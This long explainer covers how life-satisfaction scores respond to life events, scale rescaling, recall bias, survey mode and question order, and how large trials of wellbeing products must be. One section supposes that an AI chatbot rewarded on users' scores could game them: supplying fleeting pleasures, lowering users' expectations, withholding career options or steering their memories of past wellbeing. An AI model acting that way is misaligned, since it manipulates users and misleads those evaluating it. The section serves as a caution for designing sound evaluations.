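The 1978 study interviewed people only after the event, so it couldn't show how happy the accident victims had been before. A panel survey can, because it questions the same people every year. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, used 20 years of a German panel, with more than 130,000 answers to a 0 to 10 life satisfaction question, and compared people with themselves before and after six events. These are the changes for three of them, in points, with men's figures before women's:

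| Time since the event | Marriage | Death of a spouse | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | +0.31 / +0.39 | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.76 / −0.53 |
| Second year | +0.12 / +0.18 | −0.21 / −0.32 | −0.78 / −0.34 |
| Third year | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.27 / 0.00 | −0.59 / −0.34 |
| After five years | −0.08 / −0.16 | +0.31 / +0.32 | −0.52 / −0.15 |

The figures are for people who stayed married, widowed or unemployed, and are adjusted for changes in income and health. The boost from marriage was gone by the third year. Losing a spouse caused the biggest fall, but satisfaction mostly recovered within two years. Men who stayed unemployed remained much less satisfied throughout. Women seemed to recover after about four years, although the panel had only 33 answers from women who had been unemployed for five years or more.

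Other studies have found less recovery, even in the same German data. Richard Lucas, one of the study's co-authors, had earlier used a different statistical model and found that people never fully adapted to divorce, widowhood or unemployment. Mancini, Bonanno and Clark (2011) found that people vary a lot, and that those whose satisfaction fell furthest after a bereavement took much longer to recover. A 2012 meta-analysis by Luhmann, Hofmann and others found lasting declines after divorce, unemployment and the death of a spouse, but no lasting gains from marriage or childbirth. Bereavement also initially lowered life satisfaction more than mood, and its effect on life satisfaction lasted longer.

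Disability also fits the idea of a set point badly. A review by Ed Diener and colleagues, quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, concluded that people had not fully adapted to severe disability or unemployment even after many years. The effects of repeated losses can also accumulate. In *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being*, life satisfaction held steady through a second and third bereavement but dropped slightly with the fourth, fifth and sixth, and it did not recover after the sixth.

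PsyPost reports a newer German study in which unemployment caused only small, temporary falls in life satisfaction. One of its researchers suggested that it is now easier to find another job than it was in the 1990s. This result may be compatible with that of Clark and colleagues, who tracked only people who were still out of work. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* found that American men who had lost a job one or two years earlier were 0.56 points lower on the Cantril ladder, and that the gap shrank with time. The gap no longer shrank once the analysis controlled for employment, marriage and income, which suggests that men recovered because their circumstances improved rather than because they got used to losing the job.

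*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reviews this research to see how job losses from AI might affect people. It concludes that life satisfaction falls further the longer someone is unemployed, while day-to-day feelings often hold steady. A company or government that asked people only how happy they felt yesterday might therefore miss much of the harm.

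A product can easily get credit for natural recovery. Suppose a bereavement chatbot recruits widows in the first year after their husbands' deaths and surveys them again a year later. On Clark and colleagues' figures, their average would rise by about 0.7 points without any help, 14 times the gain from the imaginary debt-advice chatbot. The baseline can also mislead, since people's satisfaction often shifts before the event. Men's answers were already 0.25 points down three to four years before a divorce and 0.49 down in the final year. If a relationship app signed them up in that final year, their scores would improve after the divorce whatever the app did. In both cases the company needs a comparison group of people in the same situation.

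### The scale may move instead

Taking people's answers at face value, as in the panel studies, leads to an odd result for whole countries. Richer people and richer countries report more life satisfaction, but average satisfaction in many countries has hardly risen over decades of economic growth. This is the Easterlin paradox, after the American economist Richard Easterlin, and some economists dispute it. Easterlin's explanation is that people's material aspirations rise as fast as their incomes, so they end up no more satisfied. Angus Deaton has instead pointed to the wording of the ladder, whose top rung is the "best possible life for you". That life improves as living standards rise, so a 7 may stand for a better life now than in 1959.

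Prati and Senik write the two explanations as formulas. Let c stand for a person's circumstances, c̄ for their aspirations, h for how satisfied they really are, f for the reporting function and LS for the answer:

Treadmill: LS = f(h(c, c̄))

Rescaling: LS = f(h(c), c̄)

In the treadmill formula, higher aspirations make a person less satisfied, whereas in the rescaling formula they make the person give a lower score for the same level of satisfaction. Both formulas can produce exactly the same series of answers, so asking people how satisfied they are now, however often, can't distinguish between them.

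To measure rescaling, Prati and Senik assume that people fit the whole range of lives they can imagine onto the 0 to 10 scale:

LS = (h − k) ÷ d

Here k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up since the first survey, and d is how much the scale has stretched. They describe the same shift and stretch as R = a + bW, with a = −k/d and b = 1/d. Someone with an h of 8 answers 8 in the first survey, when k is 0 and d is 1. If k rises to 2, they answer 6. If d rises to 1.1 instead, they answer 7.3.

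Prati and Senik then use people's memories of past satisfaction as a second measurement of it. Someone who rates today how satisfied they were a year ago presumably uses today's scale. If that rating differs from the one they gave at the time, their scale may have changed. Health researchers have used a similar comparison, the "then-test", since the late 1970s to see whether illness changes patients' standards.

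Suppose 1,000 users of a health-coaching app average 7 on life satisfaction when they join and 7 again a year later. The second survey also asks how satisfied they were a year ago, and the average answer is 6. If they remember correctly, they now rate the same life a point lower than they did when they joined, so today's 7 would have been an 8 a year earlier. If the company compared only the two averages of 7, it would miss this improvement and might conclude that the app did nothing.

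People don't remember quite correctly, so the gain needs a small adjustment. Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to place themselves on the ladder and, two weeks later, to recall where they had stood. The recalled figure was 0.12 points too low on average. Standards are unlikely to change in a fortnight, so Prati and Senik treat the 0.12 as memory error. If the whole scale shifted, the app's users are now at:

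7 + (7 − 6 − 0.12) = 7.88

If the bottom stayed at 0 and the scale stretched, the calculation uses a ratio instead:

7 × 7 ÷ (6 + 0.12) ≈ 8.0

Wellbeing therefore rose by 0.9 to 1 point even though the rating stayed at 7. This gain is larger than the loss that Clark and colleagues found when men became unemployed.

### Americans since 1959, Ukrainians since 2018

In 1959, Cantril's team asked Americans where they stood on the ladder and where they had stood five years earlier. Pollsters repeated both questions at irregular intervals until 2008. The average rating of the present barely changed, from 6.59 in 1959–63 to 7.11 in 2004–08, and Prati and Senik suspect that even this rise came from switching between surveys. But each time, Americans remembered the past as worse than they had rated it at the time. If this gap reflects a change in how people used the scale, correcting for it puts satisfaction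 in 2004–08 at 12.7 on the 1959 scale if the scale shifted and 17.2 if it stretched. Americans would then be roughly two to two and a half times as satisfied as in 1959, which is closer to the near tripling of income per person.

In Ukraine, by contrast, the correction lowers the score. The average ladder score was 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, more than a year into Russia's full-scale invasion. The 2023 respondents rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56, nearly two points above what Ukrainians had reported in 2018. Prati and Senik interpret this gap as a sign that the scale had shrunk or slid downwards because people's idea of the best possible life had become much more modest. Their corrected score for 2023 is 3.26 if the scale shrank and 2.66 if it slid.

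The unchanged score looks implausible, and Ukrainians seem unlikely to have simply got used to the war. But different people answered the surveys in the two years, and those still in the country in 2023 may have had better lives in 2018 than the average Ukrainian then. This is less of a problem with Germany's panel. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Germans rated their satisfaction at 7.69, slightly above the year before. Looking back in 2022, the panel's members rated 2020 at only 6.58.

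In the American sample, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, and 20% said it was lower. Prati and Senik also found that life events explained changes in the corrected scores better than changes in the raw ones. In the German panel, having a child lowered raw life satisfaction by 0.15 points, much as Clark and colleagues had found for the years after the first year. The corrected effect was positive, though not statistically significant under the shift version. Parents may be happier than before and also have a more demanding idea of a good life.

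In British data, corrected changes correlated at 0.53 to 0.60 with people's own judgment of whether they were more satisfied than a year ago, compared with 0.34 for raw changes. This supports the correction less than it appears to, because people answer the direct question and the recall question from the same memory in the same survey. In the shift version, the corrected change is just today's answer minus the recalled one, less 0.12, so it should agree with the direct question even if that memory is wrong.

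### Scale norming and what a policy is worth

The public policy researcher Mark Fabian uses the term scale norming for what Prati and Senik call rescaling. He focuses on the case where the whole scale shifts but the distance between the best and worst possible lives stays the same. In a 2022 paper, he argued that scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction data in welfare analysis, which calculates how much good a policy does. For example, if a policy changes what people mean by a 7, some of the WELLBYs credited to it reflect only the new meaning.

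Random assignment doesn't separate adaptation from rescaling when the policy itself changes how people use the scale. Stillman and colleagues compared people who had won and lost a lottery for the right to migrate to New Zealand. The winners' incomes rose a lot and they placed themselves higher than before they left, but they reported no more wellbeing. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, since the migrants were now comparing themselves with richer people. Easterlin's treadmill would explain it equally well, because wealthy neighbours could also have made the migrants less satisfied.

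### Memories of happiness are biased too

The correction works only if people remember how satisfied they were. Prati and Senik's own earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), gives good reason to doubt that they do. It compared how more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany remembered their past satisfaction with what they had reported at the time. On average, people understated their past happiness and exaggerated how much their lives had improved. Happy people remembered more improvement than there had been, while unhappy people remembered more decline. In 2022 Prati and Senik explained the mismatch mainly as a bias in memory, but four years later they attribute most of a very similar mismatch to people reinterpreting the scale.

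The estimated rise in Americans' satisfaction depends on how much of the gap between recalled and reported satisfaction is due to memory error. Over the nine five-year steps from 1959 to 2008, recalled satisfaction was on average 0.74 points below what Americans had reported in the previous period. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 points of this gap, about a sixth, to memory error and treat the rest as rescaling. If memory error explained all 0.74 points, there would be no rescaling to correct for. Satisfaction still rose when Prati and Senik assumed memory errors of up to 0.6 points, but in the shift version a 0.6-point error lowers the 2004–08 figure from 12.7 to about 8.4.

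The 0.12 estimate of the bias comes from a two-week interval and is assumed to hold over five years. In the main test of this assumption, 557 British people recalled their income from one and two years earlier, and their average error was the same for both. But people have payslips to remind them of their income, and no similar record of their satisfaction. The bias also varies between countries, and in a South African sample it was about 0.44 points after only two weeks.

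The opposite biases of happy and unhappy people are a particular problem for the Ukrainian figures. People who are miserable in wartime probably remember 2018 as better than it felt, so the corrected scores may overstate the fall. Still, a gap of nearly two points seems too wide for faulty memory alone to explain.

Easterlin offered another explanation for the mismatch, which involves no rescaling. When people are asked how satisfied they were five years ago, they may judge their income at the time by what they want now. They would then remember being less satisfied than they reported at the time, even though their satisfaction had never changed.

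Prati and Senik accept that they haven't shown which explanation is right. They say the raw and corrected scores rest on opposite, "implausibly extreme" assumptions, and that the truth is probably in between. That seems sensible. Americans' satisfaction probably rose between 1959 and 2008, but nobody can say whether it rose by half a point or by several.

### What a system judged by the score would learn

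If adaptation is the main cause, lasting improvements lose their effect on the score. If a chatbot helped somebody find a secure home, the tenant's score would rise for a year or two and then drift back. A system rewarded on weekly answers would get more reward by offering a steady supply of small new pleasures, since each one raises the score before it fades. Adaptation also hides serious harms. On Clark and colleagues' figures, an evaluation that first surveyed women in the third year after their husbands' deaths would show no effect of the loss on their wellbeing.

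The WELLBY deals with much of this by adding up gains for as long as they last. But it requires repeated surveys, and it undercounts the benefit if scores fall because people reinterpret the scale. The debt-advice chatbot's six-month gain was 5,000 WELLBYs. If the benefit had continued at the same level for two years, but users had begun giving lower scores for the same wellbeing after six months, the correct total would be 20,000. At the Treasury's value, that is £260 million instead of £65 million. The survey answers would be the same in both cases.

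A system can also change what people expect, and Chan and colleagues describe how strongly expectations affect people's answers. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise without any change in their income or daily routine, apparently because nobody expects a pensioner to work. A companion chatbot could produce a similar rise by telling a lonely user that most people have no close friends. The user would really be more satisfied under the treadmill formula, but under the rescaling formula only their answer would have changed.

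Raising expectations has the opposite effect. Suppose a careers chatbot shows school leavers that they could train for jobs they had never considered. If this stretches their idea of the best possible life by a tenth, someone who would have answered 8 will answer 7.3 before anything in their life has changed. This 0.7-point fall is far larger than most gains software could realistically produce, so a system rewarded for the score would learn not to mention such jobs.

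Prati and Senik's recall question could help a company detect some of these effects in an evaluation. They recommend asking about current satisfaction first, then about satisfaction a year ago, and repeating both questions at the same time each year. At least once, the survey should also ask about satisfaction two weeks ago, to estimate respondents' memory error. A comparison group would need to answer the same questions so that the company could see whether the chatbot's users had revised their memories of past satisfaction more than other people had.

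The corrected score would make a poor reward because it rises when people remember being less satisfied last year, and a chatbot that stores old conversations is well placed to influence those memories. For example, it could keep reminding users how anxious they were last spring. In the shift version of the correction, if the reminders lowered users' recalled satisfaction by half a point, their apparent gain would rise by half a point.

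## How survey mode, timing and question order change the score

A company can raise or lower its users' average score by asking them the same question in a different way, even if their lives, standards and memories stay the same. The survey mode is how the question is asked, whether by an interviewer in person, by telephone, on a web page or on a paper form. In R = a + bW, changing the mode mostly changes a.

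### Why the mode matters

People tend to describe their lives more positively to an interviewer than on a questionnaire they fill in themselves. In a British panel survey that asked about job satisfaction both ways, people reported more of it to the interviewer. The economists Conti and Pudney called this the "put on a good show for the visitor" effect. Privacy also affects answers. Australians were about a third less likely to admit to money troubles face to face than on a form. On the telephone, the interviewer often can't tell whether the respondent is alone or has a spouse nearby.

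The mode also determines whether people see the scale or only hear it. The OECD regards an interview at home with show cards, which print the scale and the labels at each end, as the ideal. Without a card, respondents have to remember the scale, and on the ONS4 they also have to notice that 10 is a bad answer to the anxiety question but a good answer to the others.

### Telephone against face to face

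In *Happy Talk*, Dolan and Kavetsos (2015) compared wellbeing scores from telephone and face-to-face interviews in the Annual Population Survey, the large household survey behind the ONS4 figures. In 2011–12, interviewers phoned about half of the respondents and visited the rest. After a first visit, people could choose the telephone for later interviews, and happier people may have been more likely to do so. Dolan and Kavetsos therefore used only first interviews, about 77,000 of them.

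| Question | Telephone | Face to face | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 7.80 | 7.30 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Worthwhile | 8.05 | 7.60 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Happy yesterday | 7.68 | 7.22 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Anxious yesterday | 2.92 | 3.22 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The telephone respondents were 59 years old on average, against 50 for the others, and were more often married and about half as likely to be unemployed. Adjusting for these differences and for education, disability, region, month and day of the week removes nearly half of the raw gap in life satisfaction. The remaining 0.26 points are about as much as a university degree adds in the same data, and a little over a quarter of the 0.97 points associated with being unemployed.

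Selection may still explain some of that 0.26. First interviews could be done by telephone only if the survey had a number for the address, so they missed people who had unlisted numbers or only a mobile. The data also lacked household income, though among people in work, adding their pay barely changed the result.

People reported higher wellbeing by telephone than in face-to-face interviews. If they were raising their scores to look good, the face-to-face scores should have been higher, so Dolan and Kavetsos conclude that this motive can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that people on the telephone pay less attention, or choose answers nearer the top of the scale when a question is hard to interpret.

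Some circumstances also seemed to matter less in telephone interviews. In home interviews, people with a degree rated their life satisfaction 0.32 points higher than people with no qualifications. By telephone, the difference was 0.03. An official relying on telephone interviews alone would conclude that education does almost nothing for life satisfaction. Age may explain part of this, since a degree could matter less to the telephone respondents, who were ten years older. Unemployment had almost the same effect in both modes.

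### Web against interviewer

The best evidence on web surveys comes from an experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement* (Wright, Tomova and colleagues, August 2026). The experiment randomly assigned people aged 20 to 40 in England to a web questionnaire, a video interview or an in-person interview, and 1,692 took part in early 2024.

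Web respondents reported life satisfaction 0.27 SD lower than in-person respondents (95% CI 0.16 to 0.38), the largest gap in a study where only 8 of 111 comparisons exceeded 0.2 SD. That is about half a point on a 0 to 10 scale if answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, as Dolan and Kavetsos found in home interviews. Web respondents also reported more depression, anxiety and money trouble. Video interviews gave results much closer to those from in-person interviews.

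The interviewer's presence seems to affect scores even when the answer stays private. In the in-person group, respondents typed their answers to the more sensitive questions into a computer that the interviewer handed them. Wright and colleagues count life satisfaction among these questions, but the gap in scores still appeared.

Random assignment left the in-person group with more men and more people with few qualifications, which the analysis adjusted for. The researchers also checked whether the mode people were assigned for a second round two weeks later predicted their first-round answers, which it could not have caused. It predicted almost nothing. The experiment had no telephone group and nobody over 40, so it can't show how far web answers fall below telephone answers, or how older people respond.

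*Modes and Measurement of Subjective Well-Being in Flanders* (Verlet and Callens, 2025) reports on a less controlled example of the same change. Life satisfaction averaged 7.6 in home interviews from 2008 to 2018, and 7.3 over six surveys after the statistics office switched to web and paper forms in 2021. A pandemic began between the two periods, so some of the drop may be real. In the wider research summarised by the OECD, web scores are consistently lower, but the differences are not always large or statistically significant.

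Mode seems to distort the links between variables, such as the link between life satisfaction and smoking, much less. Wright and colleagues took two British cohort studies in which most people answered on the web and some in person, and estimated what the in-person respondents would have said on the web. The links changed by 0.004 SD on average. They describe earlier research, including Dolan and Kavetsos's, as finding small differences too, though the unemployment result fits that description better than the education result. The effect of mode is also limited because only about 10% to 20% of the people in these cohorts answered in person.

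Adding a mode variable to the analysis to correct for the problem can create a false link if people chose their mode. Suppose old age and poor computer skills both lead people to ask for an in-person interview. A young person in the in-person group then probably has poor computer skills, so youth and poor skills would look connected within that group even if they were unrelated in the whole population. In one of the two cohorts, adding the mode variable moved results further from the web-only estimate about half the time, though by tiny amounts.

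### The Global Flourishing Study

The Global Flourishing Study surveyed people in 22 countries between 2022 and 2024. It used both telephone interviews and web forms in 15 of the countries, and only web forms in seven of the most advanced. Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui (2025), in *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates Using Interviewers Versus Online Data*, found that telephone interviews tended to produce higher wellbeing scores. They also re-examined 23 earlier papers that had used the data without accounting for mode, and report that the findings differed between telephone and web respondents.

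Survey mode can distort comparisons between countries. Suppose people in two countries have equal wellbeing and would average 7.0 on the web, and that answering by telephone adds half a point. If one country collects half its answers by telephone and the other uses only the web, the first averages 7.25 and the second 7.0. The second country, probably the richer one, would wrongly appear to be doing worse.

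Dolan and Kavetsos note that the Gallup World Poll, another large international survey, has mostly used home interviews in developing countries and telephones elsewhere. If telephone interviews raise scores worldwide, as they did in Britain, Gallup's figures exaggerate the lead of rich countries, whereas the Global Flourishing Study's figures understate it.

Mode also seems to change the relationship between age and wellbeing. In *Not Flourishing*, which uses the same 22 countries, young people report being happier than other age groups when an interviewer telephones them, but less happy when they answer online.

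It is still unclear how much of this comes from the mode itself, because people in these surveys weren't assigned to a mode at random. Blanchflower and Bryson (2026), in *Wellbeing, Youth and Survey Mode*, accept that the age patterns might partly reflect who ends up in each mode and which age groups don't respond. If lonely young people tend to ignore calls from unknown numbers but fill in online forms, for example, a telephone sample would miss many of the unhappiest. In the British data, the characteristics that Dolan and Kavetsos could measure explained nearly half of the gap in life satisfaction and two-thirds of the gap in anxiety. Selection could plausibly explain a similar share of the gap in the Global Flourishing Study, but probably not all of it, because the English experiment found a sizeable gap between web and in-person answers even under random assignment.

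*A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study* (Blanchflower, 2026) continues the dispute. In a post from Harvard, the study's team calls the criticism about mode quite reasonable and says it had already noted the problem as a limitation. Both sides therefore agree that mode matters here, and the remaining question is how many published findings would change.

### Days, seasons and events

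Timing matters most for questions about affect. If a survey phones people only on Mondays and asks how happy they felt yesterday, every answer describes a Sunday. WHO-5 covers the past two weeks, which always include two weekends, so the day of the week should matter less, but scores may still differ between December and June.

The OECD prefers surveys to run all year and cover every day of the week, including holidays. Where that is impossible, it recommends fieldwork in the same period each year, spread evenly over the days of the week. It advises asking the core questions at least once a year, and more often if possible. The ONS publishes its quarterly wellbeing estimates with and without seasonal adjustment, and compares each quarter with the same quarter of other years to account for regular seasonal patterns.

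One-off events are harder to allow for. In April 2026, 63.8% of British adults said they had no say in what the government does, down from 69.2% the previous June. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) advises caution about this improvement because the fieldwork took place shortly before local elections. If a company surveys its users the week after a popular feature launches, or during a football tournament, the event could similarly affect their scores.

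### What comes before the question

The best-known evidence on question order comes from Gallup's daily poll of Americans. Angus Deaton found that people gave lower ladder scores when the interviewer had asked about politics first. The difference was about 0.6 of a rung, only a little less than the effect he estimated for losing a job. By Dolan and Kavetsos's larger British estimate of the effect of unemployment, about six in ten adults would have to lose their jobs to lower a national average that much. The earlier questions had put politicians on respondents' minds before they rated their own lives, which had not changed.

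The OECD advises putting wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, ideally straight after the screening questions. Questions about age or who lives in the household can safely come first, but questions about income, politics, employment, crime, discrimination or anything that suggests social rank should come later. A short introduction also helps to separate the wellbeing questions from whatever came before. Among the wellbeing questions, general ones should come before specific ones, and positive and negative feelings should alternate in a fixed order.

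The ONS reached a similar arrangement by testing. Interviewers ask the four wellbeing questions after the ones on household and demographics, when they have built some rapport with the respondent but haven't yet raised the subject of work (ONS, 2018). The order of the four questions has not changed since April 2011.

A large sample doesn't correct for poor question placement or a change of survey mode. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a survey of 2,000 people, the OECD's minimum, has a margin of sampling error of about 0.09 points. With 5,000 people, the size the OECD prefers, the margin falls to about 0.06. If the question follows one about politics, the average in both surveys will be off by the same 0.6 points.

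### The standing of the UK's estimates

The ONS has been working to fix Britain's national wellbeing figures since October 2024. Keoghan (2024) judged in *The Annual Population Survey*, a letter from the ONS to its regulator, that national results were still reasonably robust and headline regional results acceptable. The problems were mainly in the local authority results, which the ONS then paused. Keoghan asked the regulator to suspend the survey's accreditation, which certifies that a statistic meets the standards of the Code of Practice for Statistics. The ONS then labelled the figures "official statistics in development".

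In August 2026, McKeown and Woolford told the regulator in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs* that response to the related Labour Force Survey had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level. They proposed dropping the "in development" label but did not ask for accreditation back. They also warned that cuts to interviewer numbers and to the extra local sample still affected the Annual Population Survey. In response, the regulator cancelled the accreditation of *Personal Well-being in the UK*, which had been suspended. Humpherson explains in *Accreditation status of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey statistics* that the regulator did this because the suspension had lasted a long time and the ONS had other priorities, not because of concerns about the quality of the statistics.

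The national average is still usable with care. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) gives mean life satisfaction as 7.5 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 7.7 in early 2019 and 7.3 in early 2021. These movements are small enough for a change of mode to matter. In 2017–18, interviewers collected 43% of the wellbeing answers by telephone. If a survey with that mix moved entirely to the telephone, as a survey might when a pandemic rules out home visits, Dolan and Kavetsos's estimate implies a rise of:

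0.57 × 0.26 ≈ 0.15 points

That is three-quarters of the difference between 2019 and 2026.

Survey mode can also distort comparisons within the UK. In 2015, Dolan and Kavetsos reported that interviewers surveyed people in the far north of Scotland only by telephone and people in Northern Ireland only face to face. The ONS advises against ranking local authorities by their scores, partly for this reason.

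The next change of mode could be bigger, because the ONS plans to replace the survey with one that people answer online first. If the wellbeing questions move to it, the Flemish results suggest that average life satisfaction could fall by about 0.3 points without anyone becoming less satisfied. When a statistics office changes its questions, the OECD advises asking the old and new versions in parallel, of separate samples, to measure how much the change shifts the scores. The same method would work for a change of mode.

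### An in-app score against a national average

Suppose a company shows its users the life satisfaction question inside its app as soon as they finish a conversation, and they average 7.0. It compares them with a national average of 7.5 that interviewers collected by telephone, and worries that its product attracts unhappy people or makes them unhappy. Using the British estimates, the company could work out what the national sample would have said on a web form:

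7.5 − 0.26 (telephone to face to face) − 0.54 (face to face to web) = 6.7

Using the smaller Flemish drop of 0.3 for the last step gives about 6.9. Either way, the users are slightly above the national average, not half a point below it. The calculation is crude because it adds estimates from different years, age groups and, in the Flemish case, countries, but it is still a better guide than comparing 7.0 with 7.5 directly.

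Asking just after use adds another error, and its direction depends on the conversation. Someone who has spent half an hour discussing rent arrears with the debt-advice chatbot has been thinking about money and possibly work, two subjects that the OECD wants kept away from wellbeing questions, so their score may drop even if the advice was excellent. Someone who has just enjoyed a joke with a companion chatbot may give a higher score. Either error could be far larger than the 0.05 points that the debt-advice chatbot really adds, even if nobody chose the timing to flatter the product.

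None of these studies tested a chatbot as the interviewer. Users might answer it as they would a web form, since no person is present, or they might overstate their wellbeing to make a good impression. A voice assistant reads the scale aloud, as a telephone interviewer does. If a company adds a voice mode and its scores rise, it should check whether the new way of asking caused the rise before crediting the product. It could do this by asking a random half of its users by voice and the other half by text.

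A comparison group removes most of the effect of survey mode, timing and question order if both groups answer under the same conditions. People without the app can't answer inside it, so the company would have to send everyone the same web form on randomly chosen days, with the wellbeing questions first. The web form would then lower both groups' average scores by about the same amount, leaving the difference between them roughly unchanged. Calibration questions could adjust for the remaining effects, but those that ask people to rate a grey circle can't be used by telephone.

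## Whether a life-evaluation question can detect the effect of one intervention

One product rarely changes how people rate their whole lives by much. Even when a company assigns its app at random and surveys both groups under the same conditions, the difference between their average ratings may be too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why one cause moves the score so little

A life satisfaction answer takes in health, money, work, family and much else, and most products affect only one or two of these. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* cites a survey in which people's actual finances correlated at 0.36 with their satisfaction with their finances. That satisfaction correlated at 0.59 with a five-question measure of life satisfaction. If both links are causal and money works only through them, improving somebody's finances by one standard deviation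 (SD) raises their life satisfaction by:

0.36 × 0.59 ≈ 0.21 SD

A debt-advice chatbot that improved its users' finances by 0.1 SD would raise their life satisfaction by only 0.02 SD. Even this is probably an overestimate, since cheerful people may rate both their finances and their lives highly.

The answers are also noisy. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, asked 229 working women in Texas how satisfied they were with their lives, then asked them again two weeks later. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.96 for household income. If the women's lives hardly changed in those two weeks and the errors were random, about 59% of the variation in answers came from real differences between the women and the rest was noise. Their question had four possible answers, so the figure for a 0 to 10 scale may differ. In older studies,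 repeated answers to single questions correlated at between 0.40 and 0.66, even when researchers asked the question twice on the same day.

Lucas and Donnellan (2012), in *Estimating the Reliability of Single-Item Life Satisfaction Measures*, argue that the usual methods understate reliability because they count short-lived but real changes, such as lower satisfaction during a bad week, as error. Using four national panels with more than 68,000 people, they separated these changes from random error, which raised their reliability estimates by 16% on average. Their average reliability for a single question was 0.72, according to *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change*. A reliability between 0.6 and 0.7 seems reasonable for planning a trial.

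The scale has only eleven points, but this makes it only slightly harder to detect a small change in a group's average. Nobody can answer 7.05, but the average rises by 0.05 if one person in 20 moves from 7 to 8. Rounding answers to whole numbers adds about 0.08 to a variance of about 4 (an SD of 2 points), which reduces precision by only 2%. Rounding is a bigger problem when measuring a single user, who may feel slightly better and still answer 7.

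### How many people a trial needs

Researchers commonly plan trials to have 80% power at the 5% significance level. If the product does nothing, 5% of such trials will still find an effect. If its effect is as large as the researchers assumed, 80% will detect it.

The required number of people follows from the chance error in the gap between the two averages. With n people in each group, the standard error, which is the typical size of that error, is √(2/n) when we measure it in SD. A gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For 80% of trials to pass that line, the true effect d has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it:

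d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people. The table assumes an SD of 2 points on a 0 to 10 scale:

| Effect in SD | Effect in points | People per group | People per group with a baseline answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 392 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,568 | 1,023 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 6,272 | 4,089 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 39,200 | 25,555 |

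The last column shows how much smaller a trial can be if everyone answers the same question before it starts. Much of the variation in the final answers comes from differences in satisfaction that existed before the trial, and researchers can use the baseline answers to predict and remove that part. If the two answers correlate at r, the trial needs 1 − r² times as many people. With Krueger and Schkade's correlation of 0.59, that is 65% of the original number. The reduction is smaller in longer trials, because answers a year apart correlate less than answers two weeks apart.

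Adjusting for the baseline statistically is better than subtracting it from the final answer, because subtraction brings in the noise from both surveys. With subtraction, the trial needs 2 × (1 − r) times as many participants as it would if it ignored the baseline, where r is the correlation between the baseline and final answers. That is 82% as many when r is 0.59. When r is below 0.5, subtraction makes the trial less precise than ignoring the baseline. Asking the baseline question twice and adjusting for both answers helps more, and cuts the number of participants needed to 56% if all three answers correlate at 0.59.

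Better questions would also help, but not enough for small trials to detect the effect. If 60% of the variation in answers reflects real differences in wellbeing, a question with no noise would cut the required number of participants by 40%. Most of the remaining variation comes from differences in people's lives that have nothing to do with the app.

These numbers also change with the spread of answers, which differs between countries. The SD on a 0 to 10 question was 2.34 in *Stability and change in life satisfaction in Japan*, but it is as small as 1.5 in some rich countries. To detect a gain of 0.05 points, a trial would need about 34,300 people per group with an SD of 2.34 and 14,100 with an SD of 1.5.

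With an SD of 2, a trial of the imaginary debt-advice chatbot would need about 25,000 people per group to detect its gain of 0.05 points, or 16,400 if it also used each person's baseline answer. A department with 200,000 users could run a trial of that size. But the chatbot would cover its costs with a gain of only 0.006 points, and detecting that would take 1.7 million people per group. The chatbot could therefore be good value for money even if no trial of its own users could detect the gain.

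These numbers also apply only if everybody in the first group uses the product. If only half of them do, and the others gain nothing, the average effect is half as large and the trial needs four times as many people.

### What larger interventions achieve

Money and work plainly matter to people, so their effects are a useful comparison. McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers*, combined 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries, with 116,999 participants. After two years on average, recipients' subjective wellbeing was 0.13 SD higher (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.18) and their mental health 0.07 SD better. Larger transfers had larger effects.

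Romero et al. (2021) also reviewed transfers and estimated an average effect on psychological wellbeing of 0.115 SD in low- and middle-income countries and 0.067 SD in high-income ones. Part of the gap exists because programme types with larger effects are more common in poorer countries. Still, a company with users in rich countries should probably expect an effect below 0.13 SD even if it gave them money.

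Unemployment has a bigger effect, a loss of 0.46 points by the British estimate that HM Treasury uses. The table compares these effects, again with an SD of 2 points:

| Cause | Effect in SD | Effect in points | People per group to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, Britain | −0.23 | −0.46 | 300 |
| Cash transfers, subjective wellbeing | 0.13 | 0.26 | 930 |
| Cash transfers in high-income countries, psychological wellbeing | 0.067 | 0.13 | 3,500 |
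| Imaginary debt-advice chatbot | 0.025 | 0.05 | 25,000 |

The chatbot's 0.05-point effect is about as large as what a service would achieve by saving one user in nine from unemployment. Anyone who reports that an app raised life satisfaction by 0.3 points is claiming that it did more good than the average cash transfer. That may be true for some people, but such a claim about an ordinary product would need strong evidence.

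A very large sum of money can raise life satisfaction for years. In 2016, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 lottery players, of whom just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor (roughly $230,000). According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, the large winners were more satisfied with their lives than other players more than a decade after winning. They were much more satisfied with their finances, but not with their health or relationships.

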